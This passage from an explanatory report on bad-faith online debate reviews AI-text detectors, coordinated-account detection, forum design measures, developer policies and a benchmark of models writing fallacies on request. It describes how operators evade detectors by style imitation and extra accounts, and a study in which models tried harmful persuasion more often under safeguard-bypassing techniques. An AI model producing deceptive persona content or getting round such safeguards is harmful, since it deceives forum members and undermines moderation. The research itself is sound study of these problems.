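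Commercial detectors do much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI-written equivalents. On short reviews, the detectors wrongly flagged between 0.5 and 2.4 per cent of the human texts and missed at most 7 per cent of the machine ones. But for each kind of text, the researchers used the cut-off that worked best on the test passages themselves. The best cut-off for Pangram, the most accurate detector, was about 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels, so a moderator would not know which to choose for arguments about a cycle lane.

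The Decoder reported that Pangram remained largely accurate on passages of under 50 words, while OriginalityAI often rejected them. Pangram has since stopped classifying texts that short.

An operator can also make machine text harder to recognise by having the model imitate a particular author. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three detectors on passages of about 500 words. Two of them flagged none of the 495 human passages, and the third flagged 19. All three caught nearly everything that models had written from a simple request. When the models first read five passages by an author and imitated the style, the detectors missed 10 to 18 per cent of the results.

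*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) reports the test most like a forum. Models impersonated real Reddit and Telegram users, based on each person's earlier messages, and replied in threads where that person had replied. The machine messages averaged 136 characters. The researchers scored each detector by how often it gave a random machine message a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Existing detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.70. New detectors trained on these imitations reached 0.97, but no more than 0.72 on messages from real AI-run accounts.

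Averaging the scores of all of an account's messages helped a lot. With 20 messages per account, one of the new detectors reached about 0.97 on the real accounts too. But those accounts date from 2023 and were discovered through messages that gave them away. Newer personas may be much harder to spot, and a sealion who opens a new account after seven questions would never post 20 messages from the same one.

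*Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) describes an experiment on real forums with DarkBot, a program that asks questions to draw out information about cybercrime. On one forum it posted 103 questions in 33 threads. People answered in 22 of them, with replies that were on average 70 per cent longer than its messages. An AI-text detector gave DarkBot's messages an average score of 7 per cent and other users' messages 28 per cent. On a second forum the scores were 11 and 13 per cent, and people answered in 16 of 57 threads. The scores may mean little for such short messages, and some of the other users may have been using AI themselves. Still, a moderator who relied on these scores on the first forum would have suspected other users before DarkBot.

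### False flags against second-language writers

AI detectors can wrongly flag non-native English speakers more often than native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English exam. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays and almost none by American eighth-graders, probably because people with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the wording of the TOEFL essays sound more native, the detectors flagged fewer of them.

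Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that second-language writers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT existed. The share wrongly flagged as machine-written ranged from 0 per cent for Binoculars to 100 per cent for a simple method called Log-rank. Editing by a native speaker raised Fast-DetectGPT's false flags from 25 to 32 per cent but cut MAGE's from 17 to 8 per cent. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it can't show how much of this is bias against second-language writers.

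The best commercial detectors may have mostly stopped mistaking second-language writing for machine writing in longer texts. By its own figures, Pangram wrongly flags 0.032 per cent of second-language English. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that another company, Turnitin, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words, but most forum comments are that short.

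Even a perfect detector would do little to help the Polish-speaking resident who had a chatbot correct her English, because a flag on her comment would be partly right. Jabarian and Imas point out that detectors can't yet tell whether a model wrote a text, rephrased someone's draft or fixed the grammar. A moderator would be mistaken, though, to then take the flag as evidence that her story about the van was false.

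### Finding accounts that work together

Researchers look for coordinated accounts by comparing their actions. As *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains, they first build a network that connects each account to its actions, such as sharing a link or replying in a particular thread. They then connect pairs of accounts that have unusually many actions in common, giving more weight to closer matches, and search this new network for tightly connected groups.

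Whether an overlap between two accounts is unusual depends on what it is compared with. Suppose two accounts have each commented in 20 of the town forum's 400 threads. If they picked threads at random, they would share about one (20 × 20 / 400), so 13 shared threads would look like strong evidence of coordination. But if both people comment only on transport, and the forum has 30 transport threads, they would share about 13 by chance. Timing can help, because two strangers with the same interests will not usually reply within five minutes of each other in all 13. But a dramatic event can bring many people to one thread at once. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) gives viral trends and memes as examples of aligned behaviour that usually comes from shared emotion or identity.

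Shared wording has become a weaker clue, because language models make such surface signals easy to avoid, as *TeleTwin* (2026) observes. *Beyond Content* (2026) argues that the timing and order of an account's actions are steadier signals than its wording. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026), which examined accounts that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams, offers some support for this. Each account could pass for normal on its own, but as a group they posted and interacted in very similar ways.

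Trokhymovych and colleagues tested their detectors on these same 2023 accounts, so both encouraging results come from one careless operation. A more careful operation would also vary its accounts' posting hours.

### Whether repeated arguments give models away

Even if personas differ in wording and timing, they may keep making the same points. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave models from five companies the questions from 195 New York Times debates and compared the models' essays with 1,039 by the newspaper's human contributors. They counted a main argument as unique if it did not substantially overlap with any other from the same group, human or model, in the same debate. Of the people's arguments, 65.3 per cent were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping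 up basic hygiene but no longer anxiously pursuing sterility, while only two of the nine human writers made that case.

The gap would probably be smaller on a town forum. The newspaper invited its contributors, presumably because they had different things to say, whereas neighbours who dislike a cycle lane are likely to complain about the same lost parking spaces. The essays also ran to about 350 words, which leaves more room for an unusual argument than a forum comment does. The pattern appears only across a group of texts. A single comment would not reveal whether a model wrote it, because 77 per cent of the models' arguments matched one that a person had made.

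A careful operator could remove most of this trace by prompting the model for varied essays or assigning each persona its own argument. When the researchers asked each model for essays that differed as much as possible, the share of unique arguments rose to between 45 per cent for GPT and 82 per cent for Gemini, making the essays more varied than people's.

The choice of arguments remained a weaker sign of machine authorship. A typical model's varied essays covered only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made, and tended to miss the narrower ones. Depending on the model, between 40 and 52 per cent of its arguments matched nothing any human writer had said. To use this sign, a moderator would need honest comments on the same question to compare against, but the model's operator could read those comments too and copy their local concerns.

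Careless operators will still post similar comments, but so will honest people who consult the same chatbot, as the football fans did. Sign-up and login records might show whether one person is behind a set of similar posts, but only the people who run the forum can see those records.

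## Forum rules and designs that resist bad-faith debate

Forum operators can make bad-faith tactics harder to use without knowing which members are lying or which comments a machine wrote. For example, they can remove the reply button or limit how often anyone may post. Such measures also inconvenience honest members, and researchers have tested few of them against people who argue in bad faith.

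| Measure | What it makes harder | Evidence that it works against bad faith |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct rules | Ignoring other people's answers | Long use, but apparently no controlled test |
| Voting without replies | Drawing one person into an endless exchange | Follows from the design; effect on fake accounts doubtful |
| Posting limits | Posting a lot in a short time | Tested on chat spam, not on sealioning |
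| Identity checks | Running many accounts | Plausible; no published results |
| Moderation by a language model | Breaking a written rule unnoticed | Weak results in an early test of older models |
| Labelled bots | Keeping a discussion narrow | Two randomised experiments, but with sincere participants |

### Rules about conduct

On r/changemyview, people who post a view must hold it themselves, be open to changing it and start answering replies within three hours. In *Suggestion implement a change my view feature*, a user of the discussion site LessWrong suggested copying several of these norms, including the one against playing devil's advocate. The openness rule makes one of the political theorists' ideals a condition of posting, and it works against people who want an audience but have no interest in the replies. Moderators have to infer whether a poster is open from how the poster treats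 other people's points.

The duty applies only to people who start discussions, and the man on the town forum was a commenter. A direct reply on r/changemyview must challenge part of the view or ask for clarification, and he would have met that requirement because he only asked for clarification.

r/changemyview bans commenters from accusing others of bad faith, which protects sincere people who ask a lot of questions. But the ban also prevents a sealion's target from warning onlookers that the questions are insincere, though she can still point out that she has already given the evidence requested.

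Politeness rules may even help the man, since he would never break one, while the resident probably would have in the seventh round. Stuart Johnson, who moderated r/changemyview for several years, removed at least hundreds of comments under one of its conduct rules. He considers the rule an acceptable way to prevent flame wars but writes that it "rewards aloofness and punishes sincerity". He thinks it favours people who pretend to be wise over people with more experience and deeper convictions.

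Wikipedia's rules are better suited to handling sealioning. Its volunteers decide what an article should contain by arguing on a talk page, so they need those arguments to end. Under the April 2024 version of the guideline *Assume good faith*, editors should presume that others mean well unless there is obvious evidence that they do not. An editor who has doubts should link to the edits that raised them, and should usually criticise the conduct without mentioning motives. Repeated accusations without evidence can count as personal attacks. Editors who keep breaking the rules still face sanctions, whatever their motives.

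Wikipedia's disruptive editing guideline, in a version from the same month, describes the forum man almost exactly. It lists repeatedly disregarding other editors' explanations and adding "citation needed" tags to statements that already have a source as signs of disruption. It warns that some disruptive editors stay civil and keep to the talk pages, where they prevent others from reaching agreement. It also says that edits that are harmless individually can form a disruptive pattern. It tells editors who carry on after the community has decided against them that the rejection of their idea is "not proof that they have failed to hear you".

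The guideline recommends starting with a polite discussion, then asking uninvolved editors for their opinion, and finally reporting the person to the administrators. A report should link to several examples and be no longer than 250 to 500 words. The first block typically lasts 24 hours and later ones are longer, but administrators will usually block an account indefinitely if it is used mainly for disruption. This procedure frees the target from Claeys's double bind because outsiders decide whether the target has already answered.

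It also takes up volunteers' time, and when an operator opens a new account, the process starts over and everyone must assume good faith again. A majority could also use it to silence someone who is right. Wikipedia guards against this by limiting the guideline to "gross, obvious and repeated violations" and by welcoming minority views that have reliable sources. The procedure would be harder to copy on the town forum, because members never have to agree on a text and so never settle the cycle lane question.

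Wikipedia also restricts machine-written comments. Its information page on large language models, which explains the site's norms but is not a policy, told editors in June 2026 not to have a model generate their comments. Other editors may strike out or collapse obviously generated comments, and repeated misuse can lead to a block. Editors may use a model to refine how they express their own ideas, so the Polish-speaking resident could have one check her grammar, although the page recommends a dedicated grammar checker or translation tool instead. The rule for articles is stricter. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that in March 2026 editors overwhelmingly backed a ban on model-generated material in new and existing articles.

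The rule on comments should stop people who paste in long, recognisable chatbot essays, including some Gish gallops. It will seldom catch a sealion, whose questions are too short to look generated. Its main drawback is false accusation. In a thread on the software forum Discourse Meta, *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a critic alleges that several editors left the German Wikipedia after unfair attacks over their supposed use of AI. The critic also describes an editor who hid text in a font of size zero to trap anyone pasting the discussion into a chatbot. The suspect either avoided the trap or was not using a chatbot. These are one critic's allegations, but they describe the harm that people who worry about suspicion would expect.

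Reddit lets its communities set their own rules on AI content. *AI Rules?* (2024) found that the number of communities with such rules had almost doubled in a year, though the rules were still relatively uncommon. They were more common in large communities and less common in those where people seek support, which is arguably where invented life stories would do the most harm.

### Voting without replies

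Polis, an open-source program for public consultations, has no reply button. Participants write short statements, and other participants vote to agree, disagree or pass. The program then groups people who vote alike.

Polis stores the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, recording agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. A table with 100 statements has 100 dimensions, so Polis uses principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which people differ most, to place each participant on a two-dimensional map. People who vote alike end up close together. K-means clustering then divides the map into a few groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the group with the nearest centre and recalculating the centres.

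Polis can then rank statements by their support across all groups. If *n* members of a group voted on a statement and *a* of them agreed, the group's support is (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The added numbers keep a few votes from producing a score of exactly 0 or 1. Polis multiplies the groups' scores together, so a large group cannot outvote a small one, and a statement ranks low if even one group strongly opposes it.

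Suppose the town's 40 residents vote on the cycle lane, and Polis sorts them into groups of 30 supporters and 10 opponents. An operator then adds 30 fake voters. To defeat the proposal to extend the lane, the operator has them vote like opponents. To promote the proposal to remove the lane, the operator has them vote for removal but like supporters on everything else. The last column assumes that Polis puts the fake voters in the group they imitate and that the real voters stay in their original groups.

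| Statement | Supporters who agree | Opponents who agree | Score | Score with 30 fake voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the lane to the school | 25 of 30 | 7 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Remove the lane | 2 of 30 | 9 of 10 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

Sealioning does not work where participants vote on statements and cannot reply to each other. The man could submit "We need more evidence that the lane is safe", and people would vote on it once and move on. He could not address the resident, and nobody would see her lose her temper. Personal attacks and changes of subject are also much less effective without replies.

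Fake accounts still work on Polis because it counts accounts. The 30 fake voters pose as supporters, as Tad Furtado did in his comments, but they only have to vote, so they need no skill in argument. A language model would help them only a little, by working out how a plausible supporter would vote. Someone can also submit dozens of weak or insinuating statements, and since nobody can reply, a false one stays up unless the organisers reject it.

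Polis also prevents honest participants from explaining their votes. A resident who votes against the extension cannot say that she would support it with a different kerb, and nobody can ask her. Polis on its own is therefore closer to a survey than to deliberation.

Taiwan combined Polis with meetings. After the protests of 2014, volunteers from g0v, a civic technology community that included Audrey Tang, set up a consultation process called vTaiwan at a minister's request. In 2015 they used Polis to consult the public on Uber. Participants first divided into supporters and opponents of the company, but both groups came to back statements on matters such as insurance and licensing. Officials, taxi drivers and Uber discussed these statements in a meeting streamed online, and the government drew on them for new rules. Polis doesn't let users reply to each other, and Tang has argued that people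 have much less motive to troll when nobody can reply.

Chris Horton reported in MIT Technology Review that vTaiwan had covered 26 issues by August 2018, and that about 80 per cent had led to government action. The government was not obliged to follow the results, and a legislator who had helped to start the process complained that it lacked power. This record suggests that people can reach useful agreement without replying to each other. It is weak evidence that Polis resists manipulation, because nobody ran an ordinary forum on the same issues for comparison or measured how many trolls Polis had deterred. People also have less reason to attack a consultation that has no power over the outcome.

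### Limits on posting

Many forums limit how often an account can post, a setting that chat services often call slow mode. Joseph Seering, Robert Kraut and Laura Dabbish examined millions of messages on the streaming site Twitch in 2017 and found that restrictive chat settings discouraged spam, while bans discouraged a wider range of behaviour. A delay of a few minutes between posts suits spam, which arrives in bursts, but would make no difference to someone who asks seven questions over an evening.

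A daily comment limit would slow down someone who asks repeated questions in bad faith. If each account could post three comments a day in a thread, seven separate questions to a resident would take three days, and she might have lost interest by the second. But the limit would also apply to her, and she may have several people to answer. A forum could avoid this by limiting only questions.

An operator using a language model can easily evade the limit by adding accounts. With 30 accounts, the operator could still post 90 questions a day, which would take 18 hours to answer at 12 minutes each. Residents could read and ignore all of them in 45 minutes, so the limit does reduce the damage, but it mostly shifts the attacker's effort from writing comments to obtaining accounts.

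Threading, which displays each reply beneath the comment it answers, is a milder measure. Readers can collapse a tedious exchange and read the rest of the discussion. But Pablo Aragón, Vicenç Gómez and Andreas Kaltenbrunner found more back-and-forth between users after the Spanish news site Menéame switched from a chronological list to threads. A sealion wants that back-and-forth, so threading may spare onlookers while making things worse for the target.

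Moderators could also copy Stack Overflow, where programmers close a question that has already been answered and link it to the earlier answer. On the town forum, a moderator could mark the man's second request as answered and link to the accident figures. The resident could then stop replying without appearing to have lost the argument. This would hurt honest members when a moderator mistook a new question, such as one about junctions without a cycle lane, for an old one. Nobody seems to have tested this approach against sealioning.

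### Limits on accounts

Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found new Reddit accounts advertised at 9.3 cents each in November, and accounts registered in 2022 at 55.5 cents. At those prices, accounts for 30 personas would cost $2.79 if new, or $16.65 if registered in 2022.

Many Reddit communities accept posts only from accounts above a certain age or with enough karma, the points that users earn from other people's votes. This blocks new throwaway accounts but not older accounts that an operator has bought. It also blocks genuine newcomers, and Begeek's *Reddit change les règles* (2026) reports that Reddit wants to rely less on both requirements for that reason.

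In March 2026 Reddit announced that it would ask some suspicious accounts to prove that a person was behind them. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit expects these requests to be rare and may restrict accounts that fail. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) describes a similar system at X, a "liveness check" for accounts whose activity looks automated.

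PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) sets out the methods that Reddit is using or considering, and they prove different things.

| Method | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey (unlocking a device or security key) | A person probably took a physical action | Whether the same person runs other accounts |
| World ID (iris scan) | The credential went to a unique person | Who is using the credential now |
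| Government ID | The document belongs to a particular person | Who is using the account now |

Novaknown argues that the 34 accounts in the covert r/changemyview experiment would have passed Reddit's check because a researcher was behind each one. This is true for passkeys, since one researcher could have unlocked a device for every account. If Reddit had instead limited each person to one account, the team would have needed 34 willing people or 34 borrowed credentials.

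Even a perfect check that each account belongs to a real person would not restrict what that person posts. According to a press report quoted on Slashdot, writing posts or comments with AI does not break Reddit's own policies, although moderators may forbid it in their communities. A verified user could therefore paste in a chatbot's questions all evening. Identity checks help protect against false consensus and the volume of posts that comes from many accounts, but they offer little protection from a single sealion.

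Reddit's users worried mostly about privacy and mistakes. PPC Land reports that several said they would leave if the company required identity documents. One had lost an Instagram account after Instagram's software wrongly flagged it as a bot, and could not recover it even by sending in videos. Reddit also plans to treat comments that call an account a bot as one sign that it may be automated. People could exploit this by accusing someone whose opinions they dislike, so that Reddit demands proof that the person is human. The company has not described a specific safeguard against this.

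Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* quotes chief executive Steve Huffman promising that Reddit will not learn a user's real identity, and that the company doing the check will not learn the Reddit username. Cryptography can make such a promise less dependent on trust. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which would let people prove they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, first checks that someone is a real person who has not already received a credential. The person's device stores a secret key and combines it with each site's name to produce a different code for each site. If someone opens a second account on the town forum, the forum receives the same code again. Another site receives a different code, so the codes don't reveal that the two sites share a member.

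Such credentials would also make bans last, because a banned person could not simply open another account. An attacker would then have something to lose from Wikipedia's patient procedure. But wrongful bans would last too, so a forum that adopted credentials would need a much better appeals process.

These credentials are weakest at enrolment. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call* (Torpey, 2026) describes how World, the company behind World ID, photographs a person's face and irises with a device called the Orb. People who live far from an Orb or do not want their eyes scanned cannot obtain the credential. World now offers to install Orbs in its clients' offices, where employees may find it awkward to refuse. A forum that accepted credentials from several issuers would exclude fewer people, but one person could then open an account with each credential. People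 could also sell or lend their credentials, which would let a model post under them.

Public agencies face the same trade-off with more at stake. California's South Coast air-quality regulator, for example, is considering human checks after the CiviClick emails. Planning Magazine reports that a state bill, introduced by Senator Christopher Cabaldon in February 2026, would let agencies ignore AI-generated comments and specify that "member of the public" does not include AI systems. Agencies would still have to work out which comments were AI-generated and how to treat comments from residents who had used AI for help.

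Planners quoted by Planning Magazine prefer lighter checks, such as asking for a postcode or, in a consultation on bike lanes, whether the person cycles regularly. Neither would stop a campaign that already has a list of real residents' names and addresses. Requiring people to click an emailed link before their comment counts would do more, since a campaign that uses other people's names usually cannot open their email. But some genuine commenters would not bother to click. Online comments have made it easier for carers, shift workers and disabled people to take part, and every extra step risks losing them. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told the magazine he fears the new safeguards will discourage people.

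### Moderation by a language model

Reddit's older moderation software, Automod, mostly searches for particular words and patterns. Its intended successor, Rules Hub, uses a language model to judge whether a comment violates the intent of a community's rule (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). Moderators write the rules and choose whether the software removes a suspect comment or sends it to them for review. By August 2026, Reddit had tested Rules Hub with moderators from more than 700 communities and opened it to new communities. The company does not consider it ready to replace existing tools in larger or more complicated communities.

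A moderator could give a language model a rule that Automod could never apply, such as "Do not ask again for something another member has already provided." That would address sealioning directly, but only if the model read the whole exchange. A model could also spot a reply that changes the subject, though it would have trouble telling deflection from a fair question about someone's consistency. It could do nothing about a concern troll whose only offence is lying about which side he is on.

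Reddit does not appear to have published any error rates for Rules Hub. In an early academic test on nine Reddit communities, a language model correctly passed 92.3 per cent of acceptable posts but caught only 43.1 per cent of those that broke a rule. It did best when keywords revealed the violation and did poorly on anything more complex. At those rates, if one post in 20 broke a rule, fewer than one in four of the posts it flagged would be actual violations. Current models are far more capable, so those figures are probably too pessimistic for Rules Hub, but sealioning is among the most complex violations.

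Moderators don't have to wait for Reddit's figures, because Rules Hub lets them try a rule on old posts before switching it on and then inspect a log of its decisions. The town forum's moderators could apply a rule against repeated questions to last year's threads and count the sincere people it would have silenced. If a rule depends on judging conduct over several comments, having the software alert a moderator would be safer than letting it delete anything.

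### Openly labelled bots

A forum can also use a model to add arguments that nobody has raised. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025), researchers at the University of Zurich tested such a bot. They surveyed 66 experts on the use of AI in healthcare and compiled a list of arguments from their answers. Groups of four or five participants then discussed the subject for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the conversation with the list, chose a missing argument at random and posted it in the form "Have you considered reliability?", followed by a short explanation.

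The first experiment had 1,786 participants. Groups with the bot raised 16.2 distinct arguments on average, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. The second experiment had 2,611 participants and also tested whether revealing in the bot's name that it was an AI made a difference. The last two columns give differences from the groups without a bot, in standard deviations.

| Bot's label in the second experiment | Distinct arguments per group | Arguments per participant | How representative the discussion seemed |
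|---|---|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 | – | – |
| Participant | 16.2 | −0.01 (could be chance) | −0.07 (could be chance) |
| AI participant | 16.4 | +0.06 (could be chance) | −0.15 |
| Moderator | 17.4 | +0.23 | −0.19 |
| AI moderator | 16.6 | +0.15 | −0.19 |

Calling the bot an AI made no significant difference to the number of arguments, so a forum that wants this benefit does not need to deceive its members. The bot's role may matter more, since in the second experiment it had a clear effect only when it acted as a moderator, whether it posed as a human or was openly an AI.

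The gains are modest. The bot showed each group up to three new arguments, but groups with an AI moderator raised only 1.2 more arguments than those without a bot. A participant who only responded to one of the bot's arguments could also count as having engaged with it. People did not take part more equally, and in the second experiment those in groups with a bot felt they had less opportunity to contribute. Participants also mostly found the discussions less representative, although Vuk and colleagues had expected the opposite. Perhaps being reminded of missing arguments made people notice how much their group had left out, or perhaps they disliked the interruptions.

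None of the participants was trying to derail the conversation. This kind of bot might help when someone has tied up a thread with one narrow dispute, by giving everyone else something new to discuss. A version that answered repeated questions with a link to the earlier answer would be more useful against a sealion, because it could keep doing so with almost no effort from the residents. That version has not been tested, and it would need to recognise when a question only looked like a repeat.

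Whoever compiles the list of arguments also gains influence over the discussion. The Zurich researchers consulted experts from politics, universities and civil society across Europe, but few forums would have the resources to do that. In a small town, the council might be the only body with time to compile a list about the cycle lane, and the lane's opponents would have good reason to ask what the council had left out.

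## What models refuse and what norms they could follow

A forum can act only when someone tries to post, but the companies that build language models can act earlier by forbidding a use, training their models to decline it and closing the accounts of people who persist. The large developers all forbid some kinds of deception, but their models differ greatly in how often they refuse to write a misleading argument. Requests for help with sealioning contain very little that any of these models would refuse.

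### What developers forbid

Developers publish two kinds of rules. Usage policies apply to customers, who can lose their accounts for breaking them. Behaviour guidelines describe how the model should respond, and developers train the model to follow them.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban using its services to "manipulate or deceive people". They also ban harassment, spam, impersonation, political campaigning and lobbying. As written, these bans cover most bad-faith debate. For example, a sealion deceives his target about what he wants, and Claeys would also call this harassment.

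OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits using the company's models to mass-produce messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, or to create fake comments, fake testimonials or other astroturfing. People may still get help with a speech or talking points that a person will deliver. A dispute over a cycle lane counts as a campaign in this sense only if the town is voting on it, but the general ban on deceit applies either way.

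OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 version, a model must not write content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, but it may write persuasive political content for a broad audience. In one example, a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him relevant facts and the general case for the opponent, without tailoring the case to him. OpenAI explains that people could otherwise evade the rule by pretending to be the person they want to influence.

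In the persuasion experiments, personal information helped much less than an instruction to use facts, so this rule seems to restrict the less effective technique. The rule would allow a fact-filled case against the cycle lane addressed to the whole town, which would probably work about as well as one written for the resident. The rule may still be worth having, because a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities wrongs him even if it doesn't persuade him.

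The same version contains a broader commitment that fits exhaustion better, in which OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for "eroding participation in civic processes". Driving a resident off the town forum arguably does that, but a model would need evidence that this was the aim.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announces a rewritten Model Spec organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises three relevant values. Honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

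Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases, such as sealioning. When the man on the town forum asks a chatbot for another polite question, the model can be entirely honest with him and help him act as he chooses, but the resident, who isn't in the conversation, is still deceived. Of the three values, care seems to leave the most room for her interests.

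Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar gap. It says Claude should basically never lie to or manipulate people, but the rule against lying covers only sincere assertions, so Claude can write a persuasive essay or argue an assigned side. The constitution treats helping one person mislead another as a separate question about harm. Anthropic recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that works best across all of them. Claude should decline some requests even if only one sender in a million is dangerous, and grant others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the potential harm is low. A polite question about accident figures is surely closer to the second kind.

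Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy allows ordinary political writing but forbids deceptive uses such as fake grassroots movements. Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI prohibits passing off generated content as solely human work in order to deceive. That is close to what the man does, although he never claims to have written his questions himself. In its 2025 acceptable use policy, which was shorter and more general, xAI mostly asked users to obey the law, avoid harming people and respect the product's safeguards.

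Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk and would deal with it through its terms of service. This is a reasonable approach in one respect, because the harm depends on what people do with the text, which is hard to test before release. But it relies heavily on detecting misuse afterwards, since a company can't enforce its terms until it notices a breach.

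A published guideline does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against their developers' own rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79 per cent on average, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. That model is now old, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

### Requests for a fallacy

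The most direct test of refusal in bad-faith debate is *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026), which asked four models to deflect claims with whataboutism, a personal attack or a change of subject. The 80 claims included plain facts (Argentina won the 2022 World Cup), contested opinions and plain falsehoods (the Earth is flat). Kanke wrote 15 versions of the request, varying the fallacy, the stated purpose and whether the request named a fallacy at all. Each model answered every combination of claim and request five times, which produced 23,990 usable responses. Two other language models judged each response without knowing which model had written it.

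| Model | Refused | Complied and named the fallacy | Complied with disclaimers that undercut it | Complied with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 33.0% | 1.7% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.3% | 51.2% | 24.6% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 79.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.1% | 31.4% | 0.6% | 68.9% |

The third and fourth columns overlap because a response can both name the fallacy and disclaim it. Kanke calls the behaviour in the third column "labelled compliance", meaning that the model produces the requested fallacy and names it as a fallacy in the same response. For example, a model asked to deflect the resident's point about the junction might say that it is giving an example of whataboutism and then ask what the council has done about the potholes on Mill Road.

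Labelling the fallacy is a good answer for a student learning to recognise the tactic. It is almost useless to the town forum, because the man already knows he asked for a fallacy and can delete the label before posting the rest. The label could be more useful to the developer, and Kanke suggests using it as an easy way to monitor how often people ask for fallacies.

Refusal rates alone don't show how often a model supplies a fallacy with no label or disclaimer. GPT-5.5 refuses slightly more often than Claude, but it would supply about 144 such fallacies per 1,000 of these requests, compared with about three from Claude and about 800 from DeepSeek. This difference matters less to someone writing one comment, who can remove a label in seconds, than to someone running 30 automated personas, who has to make sure that none of them posts one.

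### Form over content

The four models refused to attack true claims about as often as false ones, with average refusal rates of 27.1 per cent for plain facts and 25.5 per cent for plain falsehoods. The rate for every claim fell between 19.3 and 30.3 per cent. By contrast, changing the form of the request could move one model's refusal rate by nearly 100 percentage points on the same 80 claims.

Much of the difference in refusal rates comes from the stated purpose of the request. Seven of the 15 versions of the request mentioned a political campaign or an intention to manipulate. On average across Kanke's published rates, GPT-5.5 refused about 99 per cent of those requests and 13 per cent of the other eight versions, while Claude refused 75 per cent and 23 per cent. DeepSeek and Grok rarely refused either kind. No model refused more than 0.6 per cent of requests for teaching examples, and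 each model labelled at least 89 per cent of its responses to them.

The two cautious models therefore mostly refused people who admitted to a suspect purpose. This has some value, since it stops careless users and lets teachers through. But people who lie to strangers on a forum are unlikely to tell a chatbot their real purpose. The 52.8 per cent also depends on Kanke's mixture of requests and would have been lower if fewer of them had stated a purpose, so it is a poor estimate of how often GPT-5.5 refused real users.

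The wording of a request also affected labelling. When the request did not name a fallacy, the share of GPT-5.5's responses with no label or disclaimer rose from 9.1 to 48.9 per cent, and Grok's from 64.4 to 98.7. Kanke attributes this to the model having no named fallacy to flag. Claude instead refused more often, declining 69.8 per cent of requests that did not name a fallacy, compared with 43.8 per cent of those that did. People in the middle of an argument rarely ask for a fallacy by name, so the rates for requests that don't name one are probably the better guide to everyday use.

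A few of Claude's responses suggested a different approach. In eight, it declined to deflect a claim, saying that the claim was true. These were the only responses, out of about 6,000, in which Kanke found a model defending the truth of the claim it had been asked to deflect. In others, Claude objected that whataboutism made no sense as a reply because the claim did not criticize anyone.

The study has several limits. The two judges agreed on 98.9 per cent of refusals, but no person checked their labels, and they agreed less often about whether a response had changed the subject. The requests were in English, and none had a follow-up, so the study did not test whether a model would still be helping in the seventh round. Newer models have also come out since the study. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* show that OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026, though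 developers can still use it, and released two GPT-6.2 models in November.

In 2025 Kowal and colleagues asked one model to persuade another, which played a member of the public, over several turns. A third model judged whether the persuader had tried. The topics ranged from harmless opinions through conspiracy theories to clearly harmful acts. Because the test counted attempts rather than successes, the researchers did not have to expose anyone to dangerous persuasion. Many of the models tried to persuade on harmful topics, and techniques for bypassing their safeguards made this more common.

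An evaluator can usually recognise an attempt to persuade from the text alone. An attempt to exhaust someone may look like an ordinary question.

### Why a question is hard to refuse

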